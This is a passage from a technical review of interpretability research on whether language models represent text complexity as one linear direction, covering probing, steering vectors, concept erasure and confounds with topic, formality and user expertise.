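of their variance. *A scale of conceptual orality and literacy* (2025) explains 52% of the variation in nine features with one component, and cites an index of formality by Sigley that explains 41% of the variation in 29. By this formula, the typical correlations are about 0.46 and 0.39. A single component captures far more than the 11% and 3% one would expect from unrelated measures, but leaves about half the variation out. Choosing the features can also make a scale look more one-dimensional. Sigley suggests dropping features that correlate weakly with the first component, which by itself raises the share that the component explains.

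The best-known analysis of this kind is by the linguist Douglas Biber, from 1988. It covered about 500 written texts from 15 genres, 87 spoken texts and some letters, according to University of Bamberg's *2.3 Dimensions of English*. Biber extracted seven dimensions from 67 grammatical and lexical features and interpreted six of them. The first runs from involved language, such as conversation, to informational language, such as academic prose.

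A later paper, *On the complexity of discourse complexity* (1992), analyzed 33 markers of complexity in 23 registers. It found that spoken registers all had the same pattern of complexity and differed only in how much of it they had, while written registers also differed in the kinds of complexity they had. A single direction might therefore describe transcripts of speech well but fail on contracts, novels and research papers.

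*Dimensions of text complexity in the spoken and written modes* compared four models of how complex grammatical structures occur together and concluded that grammatical complexity alone has several dimensions, largely the same ones in speech and writing. One dimension consists of phrases that modify nouns, as in "a sharp rise in the cost of home insurance". Texts with many such phrases tend to have few clauses like "because they thought it would rain". Both make sentences longer, so a vector for sentence length could represent either or a mixture of the two.

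Structures that barely correlate across individual texts can correlate strongly across the averages for conversation, fiction, news and research articles, because averaging removes the differences within each register. A difference-in-means vector from two very different genres also averages within each genre, so it tends to make complexity look more unified than it is among, say, news articles.

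### What BERT's activations contain

Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, probed separately for many of the components of complexity. For 23,943 English sentences, they took the activation of BERT at a marker token in front of the sentence and trained a linear probe for each of 68 features at each of its 12 layers. Since many features depend on how long a sentence is, they also computed each feature's rank correlation with sentence length. The table gives averages for some groups of features:

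| Features | Linear probe | Sentence length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and links of the grammatical tree | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Use of subordinate clauses | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Sentence length and word length | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| All 68 features | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The probes for tree structure could mostly be measuring length, unlike those for vocabulary. But the vocabulary features count how many different words a sentence contains, so they don't show whether BERT represents rare words.

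In the baseline, the group for sentence length and word length has only two members, and sentence length's correlation with itself is 1. If 0.52 is the plain average of the two correlations, sentence length and word length correlate at only about 0.04. The two ingredients of the Flesch–Kincaid grade were therefore almost unrelated across these sentences, so a model processing one sentence at a time would benefit little from merging them.

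Miaschi and colleagues also grouped the features by how the probes' scores rose and fell across layers. The groups mixed features from different linguistic categories. One contained sentence length, the depth of the grammatical tree and the frequency of determiners such as "the". Features in the same group need not share a direction, because the grouping uses only the scores, and two probes can have the same scores in every layer even if their weights are at right angles.

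Different components were also easiest to read at different layers. BERT's activations lost information about sentence and word length from the first layers onwards, while information about subordinate clauses built up in the middle layers. For current models, these results are mainly a reason to compare directions at several layers.

More recent models show something similar for individual words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover each token from its own activation in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest in roughly the middle half of the network. It partly recovered later, then fell again near the end. Performance on several tests of meaning also stalled or fell at around 40 to 60% of the depth, so the activations did not simply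 lose information about wording as they gained information about meaning.

They also gave the models a sentence, a paraphrase, and a third sentence that used many of the same words but had a different meaning. At every depth, overlap in wording affected which activations were closest, though less in the later layers.

A vector for word rarity could represent particular words instead of rarity, especially in early layers. If "renal" replaces "kidney" in many of the texts, part of the vector will represent those particular words. One way to guard against this is to use different words in each half of the data and compute a vector from each half. If the two vectors are still similar, particular words cannot explain the similarity. A model may also keep information about a word's rarity in layers where the word itself is hard to identify, so failing to identify the word does not imply that the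 information about rarity is gone.

### Autoencoder features that change complexity

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from research on detecting machine-written text. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, picked out the features of Gemma 2 2B that best separated human from machine writing. They added the direction of each feature to the activations at various strengths, and GPT-4o described how the output changed. They also read the texts in which each feature was most active. Four features from layer 16 bear on complexity:

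| Feature | Effect of adding it | Where it is most active |
|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Sentences with many clauses | Numbers, brackets and other scientific-looking tokens |
| 12390 | Sentences with many clauses | Linking words in discussions of research |
| 1416 | Philosophical or metaphorical explanations | Documents with missing formulas |
| 6513 | Unnecessary background detail | Informal opinions, with phrases such as "I mean" |

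Subtracting features 3608 and 12390 gave short, choppy sentences. Different features changed sentence structure, abstraction and amount of detail, which suggests that Gemma can vary these separately. However, the descriptions of these changes come from GPT-4o, not from measurements of sentence length or word rarity. Feature 3608 may also have made the vocabulary harder without GPT-4o mentioning it.

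Features 3608 and 12390 could be two pieces of one direction, like neighbouring features on the weekday circle. The autoencoder is public, so anyone can compute the cosine similarity between the two features' columns.

The texts that activate a feature often have little to do with the feature's effect when it is added to the model's activations. One of the texts in which feature 3608 was most active gives tips to school leavers and then turns into a list of bare numbers, with no complex sentences. Feature 12390 is the only one whose activating texts fit well with its effect.

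Kuznetsov and colleagues call three of these features domain-specific: 12390 for scientific papers, 1416 for how-to guides and 6513 for finance. Each feature detects machine writing best in its own domain but may also be active in others, so these results don't show that a model has a separate complexity direction for each subject.

### Varying the parts separately

A more decisive test would use texts in which the parts of complexity vary independently. For each of several hundred passages on different topics, the researcher would write eight versions, covering every combination of short or long sentences, common or rare words, and few or many ideas. The researcher would change sentence length by splitting or joining sentences while keeping the words, word rarity by using synonyms with about the same number of letters, and idea density by replacing examples and repetition with more ideas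 on the same topic. Changing idea density also changes the content, so the density vector will only be meaningful if it is computed from passages on many topics.

The vector s is then the average activation of the four versions with long sentences minus that of the four with short ones, averaged over passages. Rarity and density are balanced across the two groups, so their effects cancel. The vectors r and d are defined the same way.

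Noise lowers the cosine between two estimated vectors, so a cosine of 0.7 could mean that they are identical but poorly measured. To correct for this, the researcher splits the passages into two random halves and computes each vector twice. If q_s is the cosine between the two estimates of s, and q_r the cosine between those of r, the true cosine between s and r is approximately

observed cosine / √(q_s × q_r)

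where the observed cosine compares s from one half with r from the other. The table shows invented results for each arrangement. For the inseparable subspace, it assumes that texts lie on an arc and that each of the three changes moves a text 60 degrees along it.

| Invented cosines | Shared direction | Separate directions | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector, two random halves | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
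| Sentence length and word rarity | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Sentence length and density | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Word rarity and density | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Word rarity in otherwise simple and otherwise complex versions | 0.88 | 0.87 | −0.45 |

After correction, the cosine between sentence length and rarity is 0.88/0.90, or 0.98, for the shared direction and 0.06 for separate ones. The arc looks like a shared direction in the first four rows because averaging over all versions hides the curve, but the curve is visible in the last row. Making the words rarer moves the activation of an otherwise simple text from 0 to 60 degrees along the arc, and that of an otherwise complex text from 120 to 180 degrees. These two shifts have a cosine of −0.5, or −0.45 before correction. The researcher can then compute the separability index on the same balanced texts, where a dependence between the coordinates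 cannot come from rare words and long sentences occurring together.

Vectors from randomly labelled versions, which also serve as a control for steering, would show how large a cosine can arise by chance. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even meaningless vectors can have sizeable cosines. For the same reason, the comparison is worth repeating after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction.

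An intermediate result seems most likely (perhaps 60%), because the parts of complexity are moderately correlated in text, and a model predicts text better if it can use both the general tendency and the exceptions. For example, a corrected cosine of 0.5 for every pair would mean that each vector consists of a shared part and a part of its own, with equal squared lengths.

Steering with each vector would test whether the model also treats the parts separately when it writes. If there is a shared direction, adding s should make words rarer as well as sentences longer. But rarer words would not be enough to establish a shared direction. After writing a few long sentences, the model may choose rarer words because the two go together in its training data, even if s has no direct effect on vocabulary.

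Keeping the text fixed avoids this problem. At a point where either "buy" or "purchase" would fit, the researcher adds a vector and measures the change in the log-odds of "purchase". Suppose r raises them by 1.0 on average over many such pairs. If s of the same length raises them by 0.9, the two vectors have almost the same effect on vocabulary, but if it raises them by only 0.05, s has hardly any effect. The researcher can test sentence length in the same way, by measuring the log-odds of a comma against a full stop wherever a sentence could end.

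If the complexity levels lie on an arc, adding any fixed vector would work poorly, because it would move the activation off the arc and into a region that ordinary texts don't reach. The researcher would instead have to move the activation to another level's position on the arc, as Engels and colleagues did with the days of the week.

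## Separating complexity from topic, tone and intended audience

A vector that orders texts by complexity, or changes the reading level of a model's answers, may represent something else, because complex texts are often about specialist subjects, formal in tone and written for readers who know the field. Any of these properties could explain much of the evidence so far. To rule one out, a researcher needs texts or prompts in which that property varies independently of complexity.

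### Crossing topic with level

For topic, the smallest useful set has four groups of texts. Suppose their average projections onto a proposed complexity direction are:

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Physics | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Complex texts score 2.0 higher than simple ones in both topics. A direction that only detected physics would show no difference within a topic, so topic can't be the whole explanation. But physics texts also score 1.5 higher than cooking texts of the same level, so comparing raw scores across topics is misleading. A score of 2.5 is typical of a simple physics text, but a recipe with that score is three-quarters of the way from simple to complex. After subtracting each topic's average (2.0 for cooking and 3.5 for physics), simple texts score −1.0 and complex ones 1.0 in both topics.

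In an unbalanced collection, topic would inflate the level effect. If 80% of the complex texts but 20% of the simple ones were about physics, the effect would appear to be 2.9 instead of 2.0.

The extra 1.5 points for physics could arise because the direction partly represents physics as a topic, or because the physics texts contain harder ideas even in plain words. Scoring some very easy physics texts would help to tell these apart. If harder ideas cause the gap, a text explaining that a ball rolls faster down a steeper slope should score about the same as a simple recipe. If the direction partly represents the topic, the text should still score about 1.5 points higher.

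Two topics could show the same level effect by chance, so a real study would need perhaps twenty. The researcher can also compute a separate complexity vector for each topic. High cosine similarities between these vectors, after correcting for noise, would be evidence of a shared direction. If the similarities are low, each topic has largely its own complexity vector, even if projections onto the average vector rise with level in every topic.

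*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) uses half of this design, varying style while keeping the topic constant. It relates eight groups of stylistic features to how widely the texts' embeddings spread out. Keeping the topic constant rules it out as an explanation for differences in spread within that collection, but can't show whether style has the same effect in other topics.

### Testing on unseen topics

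Testing a probe on topics left out of its training also makes topic vocabulary less useful, but the score means little on its own.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a way to interpret the result. Garg compares a probe's score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's share of the available improvement is

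U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes for whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, a floor based on sequences of letters and words reached 97 to 99% accuracy, so a probe's success there is weak evidence that it detects truth. When Garg trained the floor on these statements and tested it on ones about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The published probes still reached 97%, so U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

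The floor for complexity would fall much less, because complex text tends to have long words and long sentences in every topic. Suppose that on unseen topics a probe explains 60% of the variance in human ratings and surface features explain 45%, while disagreement among raters limits any method to 90%. Then U = (0.60 − 0.45)/(0.90 − 0.45), or one third. This would show that the probe relies on more than topic vocabulary and simple counts, but it could still be detecting formality, which carries over between topics just as easily.

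A probe that detects specialist subjects could also pass this test if the researcher pools the unseen topics when computing the correlation. After training on physics and cooking, it might give high scores to chemistry texts and low scores to gardening texts, regardless of their complexity. The researcher should therefore compute the correlation separately within each unseen topic, so that differences between subjects can't contribute to it.

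### Erasing one property and testing for the other

Concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover topic, after which the researcher checks whether complexity is still readable. The standard method is *LEACE* (2023). It makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, that gives every topic the same average activation. Equal averages are exactly what prevents a linear probe from doing better than a constant guess. If μ is the overall average activation and Σ the covariance of the activations, the erased activation is

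h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations to equal variance in every direction, P picks out the part that separates the topics, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling.

To see what this does in the cooking and physics example, give each text a second number, which is 0 for cooking and 3 for physics. Going from cooking to physics then changes the activation by (1.5, 3), and going from simple to complex changes it by (2, 0). Erasing topic removes all variation along (1.5, 3). The only information left is the first number minus half the second, which gives the middle column of this table:

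| Texts | Before erasure | Topic erased, balanced texts | Topic erased, unbalanced texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cooking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Complex cooking | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Simple physics | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Complex physics | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

With balanced texts, the topic effect disappears and the level effect stays at 2.0. The researcher should train a new complexity probe on the erased activations, because the old one may have relied on directions that no longer vary. If the new probe does about as well as the old one, a linear probe can read complexity without topic. Erasing twenty topics can remove up to 19 directions, so for a fair comparison the researcher should also erase twenty randomly assigned labels and measure how much accuracy drops when the labels are unrelated to topic.

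In the reverse order, erasing complexity removes variation along (2, 0), but the second number still separates physics from cooking perfectly. Real activations would nearly always pass this test, because topics differ in many directions and losing one rarely matters. A harder test is whether a new probe can still tell specialist subjects from everyday ones. If it can't, the supposed complexity direction was mainly a direction for specialist subjects.

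In the last column, the researcher fits the eraser to the unbalanced collection, where 80% of complex texts and 20% of simple ones are about physics. The average physics text there differs from the average cooking text by (1.5, 3) + 0.6 × (2, 0) = (2.7, 3), so the eraser removes part of the level effect along with the topic. Physics and cooking texts now have the same average score, 1.4. But among texts of the same level, physics scores 1.2 lower than cooking, so a probe that is also given the level can still recover the topic. Complex physics texts and simple cooking texts, the two largest groups, are now only 0.8 apart.

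He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that if two labels are associated, linearly erasing one from the whole collection either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the erased label readable within groups. They tested this on image embeddings from four models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. The erased attribute was still readable within groups in all four models. The stronger the association, the more the results of a test on the whole collection differed from those of a test within groups.

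Their remedy is to erase only the differences within each group. In the example, this would remove (1.5, 3), the difference between physics and cooking at a fixed level, even from the unbalanced texts. Fitting an ordinary eraser to a balanced, crossed set of texts has the same effect. The researcher must test either eraser on other texts, because a linear probe fitted to the eraser's own data is guaranteed to do no better than chance. The activations may also retain non-linear information about topic.

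### Formality and emotional tone

Formality is harder to separate from complexity because formal writing favours the long words and full sentences that make a text complex. They are still different properties, as four versions of one warning show:

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Don't eat this if nuts make you ill, OK? | Please do not eat this if nuts make you ill. |
| Complex | Yeah, anyone with a hypersensitivity to nuts should totally give this a miss. | Individuals with a hypersensitivity to nuts should refrain from consuming this product. |

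A complexity direction should give both complex versions a higher score than both simple ones, with roughly the same gap in each column. A formality direction would give both formal versions higher scores, so the simple formal warning would score higher than the complex informal one. With a direction that mixes the two, scores would rise with both complexity and formality, as they did in the physics example. Such a direction could give a plainly worded official letter the same score as a technical chat between friends.

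Human ratings of both formality and complexity are available, at least for single words and short phrases. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) uses separate ratings of each to fit directions in word embeddings. The underlying data also include judgements of which phrase in a pair, such as "letter" and "communication", is more formal or more complex. With both ratings for the same words, a researcher could test whether a complexity direction correctly ranks equally formal words by complexity. A test on single words can't establish whether the direction also works for sentence structure.

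Formality is a serious alternative explanation for a complexity vector's effect because it is unusually easy to steer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed vectors for 36 writing preferences in a Qwen and a Llama model. Formal and informal tone were both among the ten most effective in each model, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least effective. Even if a complexity vector only partly captures formality, it could therefore make answers much more formal, which would probably raise their reading grade level.

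A formality vector can test whether the complexity vector is only changing formality. If adding the formality vector raises the reading level as much as the complexity vector does, the two may represent the same property. If it makes answers formal without making them harder to read, formality can't explain the complexity vector's effect. The test needs more than one kind of task, because Subbiah and colleagues found that many of their vectors worked much less well for summaries and emails than for the short questions they were computed from. A formality vector that fails to change the reading level of summaries may simply work poorly on summaries.

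There is less reason to worry about emotional tone, though the evidence is indirect. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a Llama 3 model towards six emotions and collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. At moderate steering strengths, the emotion became stronger and the text remained comprehensible. However, the raters judged how clear and coherent the text was, not its reading level. About 70% of them had a university degree, so they could have found a text clear even if a ten-year-old couldn't follow it.

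### The reader the model has in mind

People use simpler language with children and beginners, so a model might set the reading level of an answer based on its representation of how much the user knows. Fuentes and Mueller tested this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They wrote one set of sentences in which the user claims expertise, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another in which the user is a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They subtracted the average activation on the second set from the average on the first to get an expertise vector, e.

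The two example sentences are about equally complex. Each has eight words, and their Flesch–Kincaid grades are 2.3 for the expert and 3.8 for the novice. If the other sentences are similar, a difference in complexity between the texts e came from can't explain its effects.

The models then answered questions that GPT-5 had written for 20 professions, 100 for each, ranging from what an apprentice would ask to what a veteran would ask. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, adding e at a middle layer raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting e lowered it. The effect varied in size between professions. Fuentes and Mueller chose the steering strengths partly by how much they changed the reading level of answers to apprentice questions from the same set, so the effect may look somewhat larger than it would on new questions.

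Steering with e also changed the content of the answers. When asked what to include in a first pull request, which is a proposal to change shared code, Llama began by defining the term if steered towards novice. It went straight to advice when steered towards expert or not steered at all. Fuentes and Mueller acknowledge that a change in reading level may reflect content as well as style.

They also projected the last token of each prompt onto e to obtain an expertise score. For nearly every profession, users who claimed a relevant job scored higher than users who claimed an unrelated one. Adults scored higher than children, and, except in Gemma 2 2B, college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college.

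The score also varied with characteristics that have no bearing on expertise. In Gemma 2 2B, it was higher for users described as White or Black than for those described as Hispanic or Asian. In Gemma 2 9B, it was high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Race and gender had little effect on the reading level of the answers, but age, education and socioeconomic status did affect it. High-income users mostly got more complex answers than low-income users.

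These results provide some support for a complexity direction separate from expertise. If e simply represented the complexity of the upcoming answer, differences in the expertise score should usually come with differences in reading level. The vector also affects decisions that involve no prose. When the models were asked to answer "Yes" or "No" on whether a company should hire a job applicant, adding e to Gemma 2 2B raised the share of "Yes" answers from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 25%. However, e is probably not specific to expertise either, because it has a high cosine similarity with vectors for several other qualities that employers value.

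The mismatch between expertise score and reading level could also be a matter of scale. By construction, the average expert and novice sentences differ by exactly the length of e when projected onto it. Steering with α = 5, the strength used to raise reading level, moves the activation five times that far. If mentioning the user's race shifted the score by a tenth of the gap between expert and novice, and reading level responded in proportion, the effect would be a fiftieth of the steering effect and could easily go unnoticed. This comparison is rough, because Fuentes and Mueller computed e from averages over all tokens but measured the score at the last token. Still, the lack of a visible effect doesn't prove that expertise and reading level have separate representations.

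The study also weakens the case for a complexity direction, because a vector computed from statements about the user changed the reading level of the answers. A vector computed from texts for beginners and texts for specialists may likewise change reading level by changing the model's representation of the intended reader, and the existing steering results can't rule this out.

Prompts in which the user's expertise doesn't match the requested complexity would be more informative. Two examples are "I'm a cardiologist. Explain heart failure in words a child could follow" and "I've never studied biology. Explain heart failure in the style of a medical journal". At the end of each prompt, the projection onto a complexity direction should reflect the requested style, and the projection onto an expertise direction should reflect the user's expertise.

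A model may have separate directions for text complexity and the user's expertise, and use its estimate of expertise to set the reading level of its answer. To test this, a researcher could add the expertise direction at an early layer while holding the projection onto the complexity direction fixed at later layers. If adding the expertise direction no longer raises the reading level, expertise affects the level through the complexity direction. If the level rises as before, expertise affects it in some other way, and the complexity direction may have no effect on it.

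Earlier evidence that models represent their users is weaker than it first appeared. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat 13B to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Garg found that a classifier given only the conversation's text was 92 to 98% accurate, compared with 94 to 98% for the published probes. The role-played conversations revealed these attributes, so their wording could account for the probes' accuracy.

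### Why a low cosine is not enough

A cosine near zero between the complexity vector and the vectors for topic, formality and expertise is not enough to conclude that the complexity vector is independent of them.

Properties can be correlated even if their directions are at right angles. If u is the complexity direction, f is the formality direction and Σ is the covariance of the activations, the correlation between the two projections is

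uᵀΣf / √(uᵀΣu × fᵀΣf)

Texts' projections onto a complexity direction and a formality direction can be correlated even when the two directions are orthogonal. Suppose the complexity direction is u = (1, 0) and the formality direction is f = (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If the projections onto u and f each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because formal texts tend to be complex, then their correlation is also 0.8. The projection onto u therefore predicts 64% of the variance in formality.

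Later layers can also mix directions that are orthogonal in an earlier one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examines directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. Removing either of two orthogonal directions changed how strongly later activations aligned with the other. The paper therefore proposes a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged in every layer examined.

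*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) assumes that each activation is a sum of a few feature vectors and shows that, when these vectors are nearly orthogonal, changing one feature distorts the output only slightly. A low cosine between two feature vectors is therefore an encouraging sign, but its reliability depends on how well the assumption fits a real model.

A vector used for comparison may also be misleading. Sadeghi and Becker found that in Gemma, the difference-in-means vector barely separated true statements from false ones. A random true statement scored higher than a random false one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But steering with this vector changed the model's behavior. A formality vector that hardly detects formal text may likewise control formality. Removing only the direction a formality probe uses could therefore leave in place the direction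 that matters for steering.

### Checking what steering leaves unchanged

Intervening on the model tests independence more directly. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to score such tests, using facts about things such as cities. It takes the part of the activation that should hold a city's continent, and replaces its value in a prompt about Paris with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. The "cause" score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the "isolate" score is how often the others stay the same. The final score is their average.

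For complexity, the researcher would swap the projection onto u between a request for simple language and a request for academic language. The reading level should change, while the topic, tone and facts stay the same. Reporting both scores is better than reporting only their average, because a direction with no effect still averages 50% by leaving everything else unchanged. Huang and colleagues also point out that failing to separate two attributes can itself be a finding, because the model may not store them separately.

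Braun and colleagues carried out a simpler check on their summaries. They steered towards topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability in turn, and measured all four properties each time. The readability vector did not affect the other three properties except at very large strengths, where the text was breaking down. At moderate strengths, the topic, sentiment and toxicity vectors did not affect readability.

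The only clear interaction was that steering towards toxicity also made the summaries more negative. Steering towards negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. The cosine between two vectors cannot show this asymmetry because it is the same in either order.

The check makes topic and sentiment less likely as explanations for the readability vector, but it did not cover formality or intended audience. The sophisticated summaries in the training pairs are probably also more formal than the simple ones and suited to better-educated readers. The topic scores only measure whether a summary is still about the same general subject, so they would not show whether individual facts were lost.

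In 50 summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, readability steering produced 12 invented facts and sentiment steering produced 19, which also fits the idea that readability depends mostly on wording. But if these errors occur independently, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards complex text gave two contradictions in 25 summaries and steering towards negative sentiment gave three, compared with one in unsteered summaries. These counts are too small to add much evidence.

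### How far complexity can be separated from meaning

Complexity is easier to separate from topic than from content. Topic is the general subject of a text, while content is everything the text conveys about it. "Heavy things are hard to push" and a proof that energy is conserved are both about physics, but their content is very different.

An experiment can vary linguistic complexity while keeping the content fixed, but it can't do this with conceptual complexity, because the difficulty of the ideas is part of the content. Better datasets or probes would not remove this limit.

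There could still be a direction for conceptual complexity, along which texts with harder ideas score higher whether they are about physics, law or cooking. The crossed design and transfer to unseen topics could both provide evidence for it. This direction would apply across topics but would still represent part of a text's meaning.

Even linguistic complexity can be only approximately separated from content, because plain words are often less precise. "The doctor gave her something for the pain" does not mean quite the same as "the physician prescribed an analgesic", since a doctor can prescribe a drug without handing it over. Replacing a technical term with a definition can preserve its meaning, but the definition is usually longer. "Heteroscedasticity", for example, becomes "the errors are more spread out in some parts of the data than in others", which is 15 words. A writer who must use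 plain words and keep to the original length will often have to leave something out.

Braun and colleagues give an example of such a loss. Gemma 3 27B summarised a machine learning paper twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with steering and a prompt for simple language. The neutral summary mentions quantile regression and an intermediate function that helps estimate approximation error. The simple summary leaves out quantile regression and describes the other contribution as "a new method for estimating how well the model is working". It is much easier to read but much vaguer about what the researchers did. The simplest answers in the Causal-Steer experiment were also less accurate.

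To measure how much of a complexity vector comes from lost information, a researcher could delete the kinds of details that simplification removes, leave the rest of each text unchanged, and compute a second vector from the texts before and after. The researcher could then remove the complexity vector's component along this second vector. If the remaining vector still orders content-matched pairs by complexity, lost detail does not fully explain the original vector. But simplification and loss of detail occur together in most human writing, so a model may have learned to represent them partly as one property. In that case, removing the component for lost detail would also remove part of what the model uses to recognise simple text.

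Strictly requiring both versions to contain the same information skews the pairs towards everyday subjects, where most words have plain synonyms, and excludes many texts on law, medicine and science. A direction found using only the remaining pairs may not apply to the specialist texts that people most need simplified.
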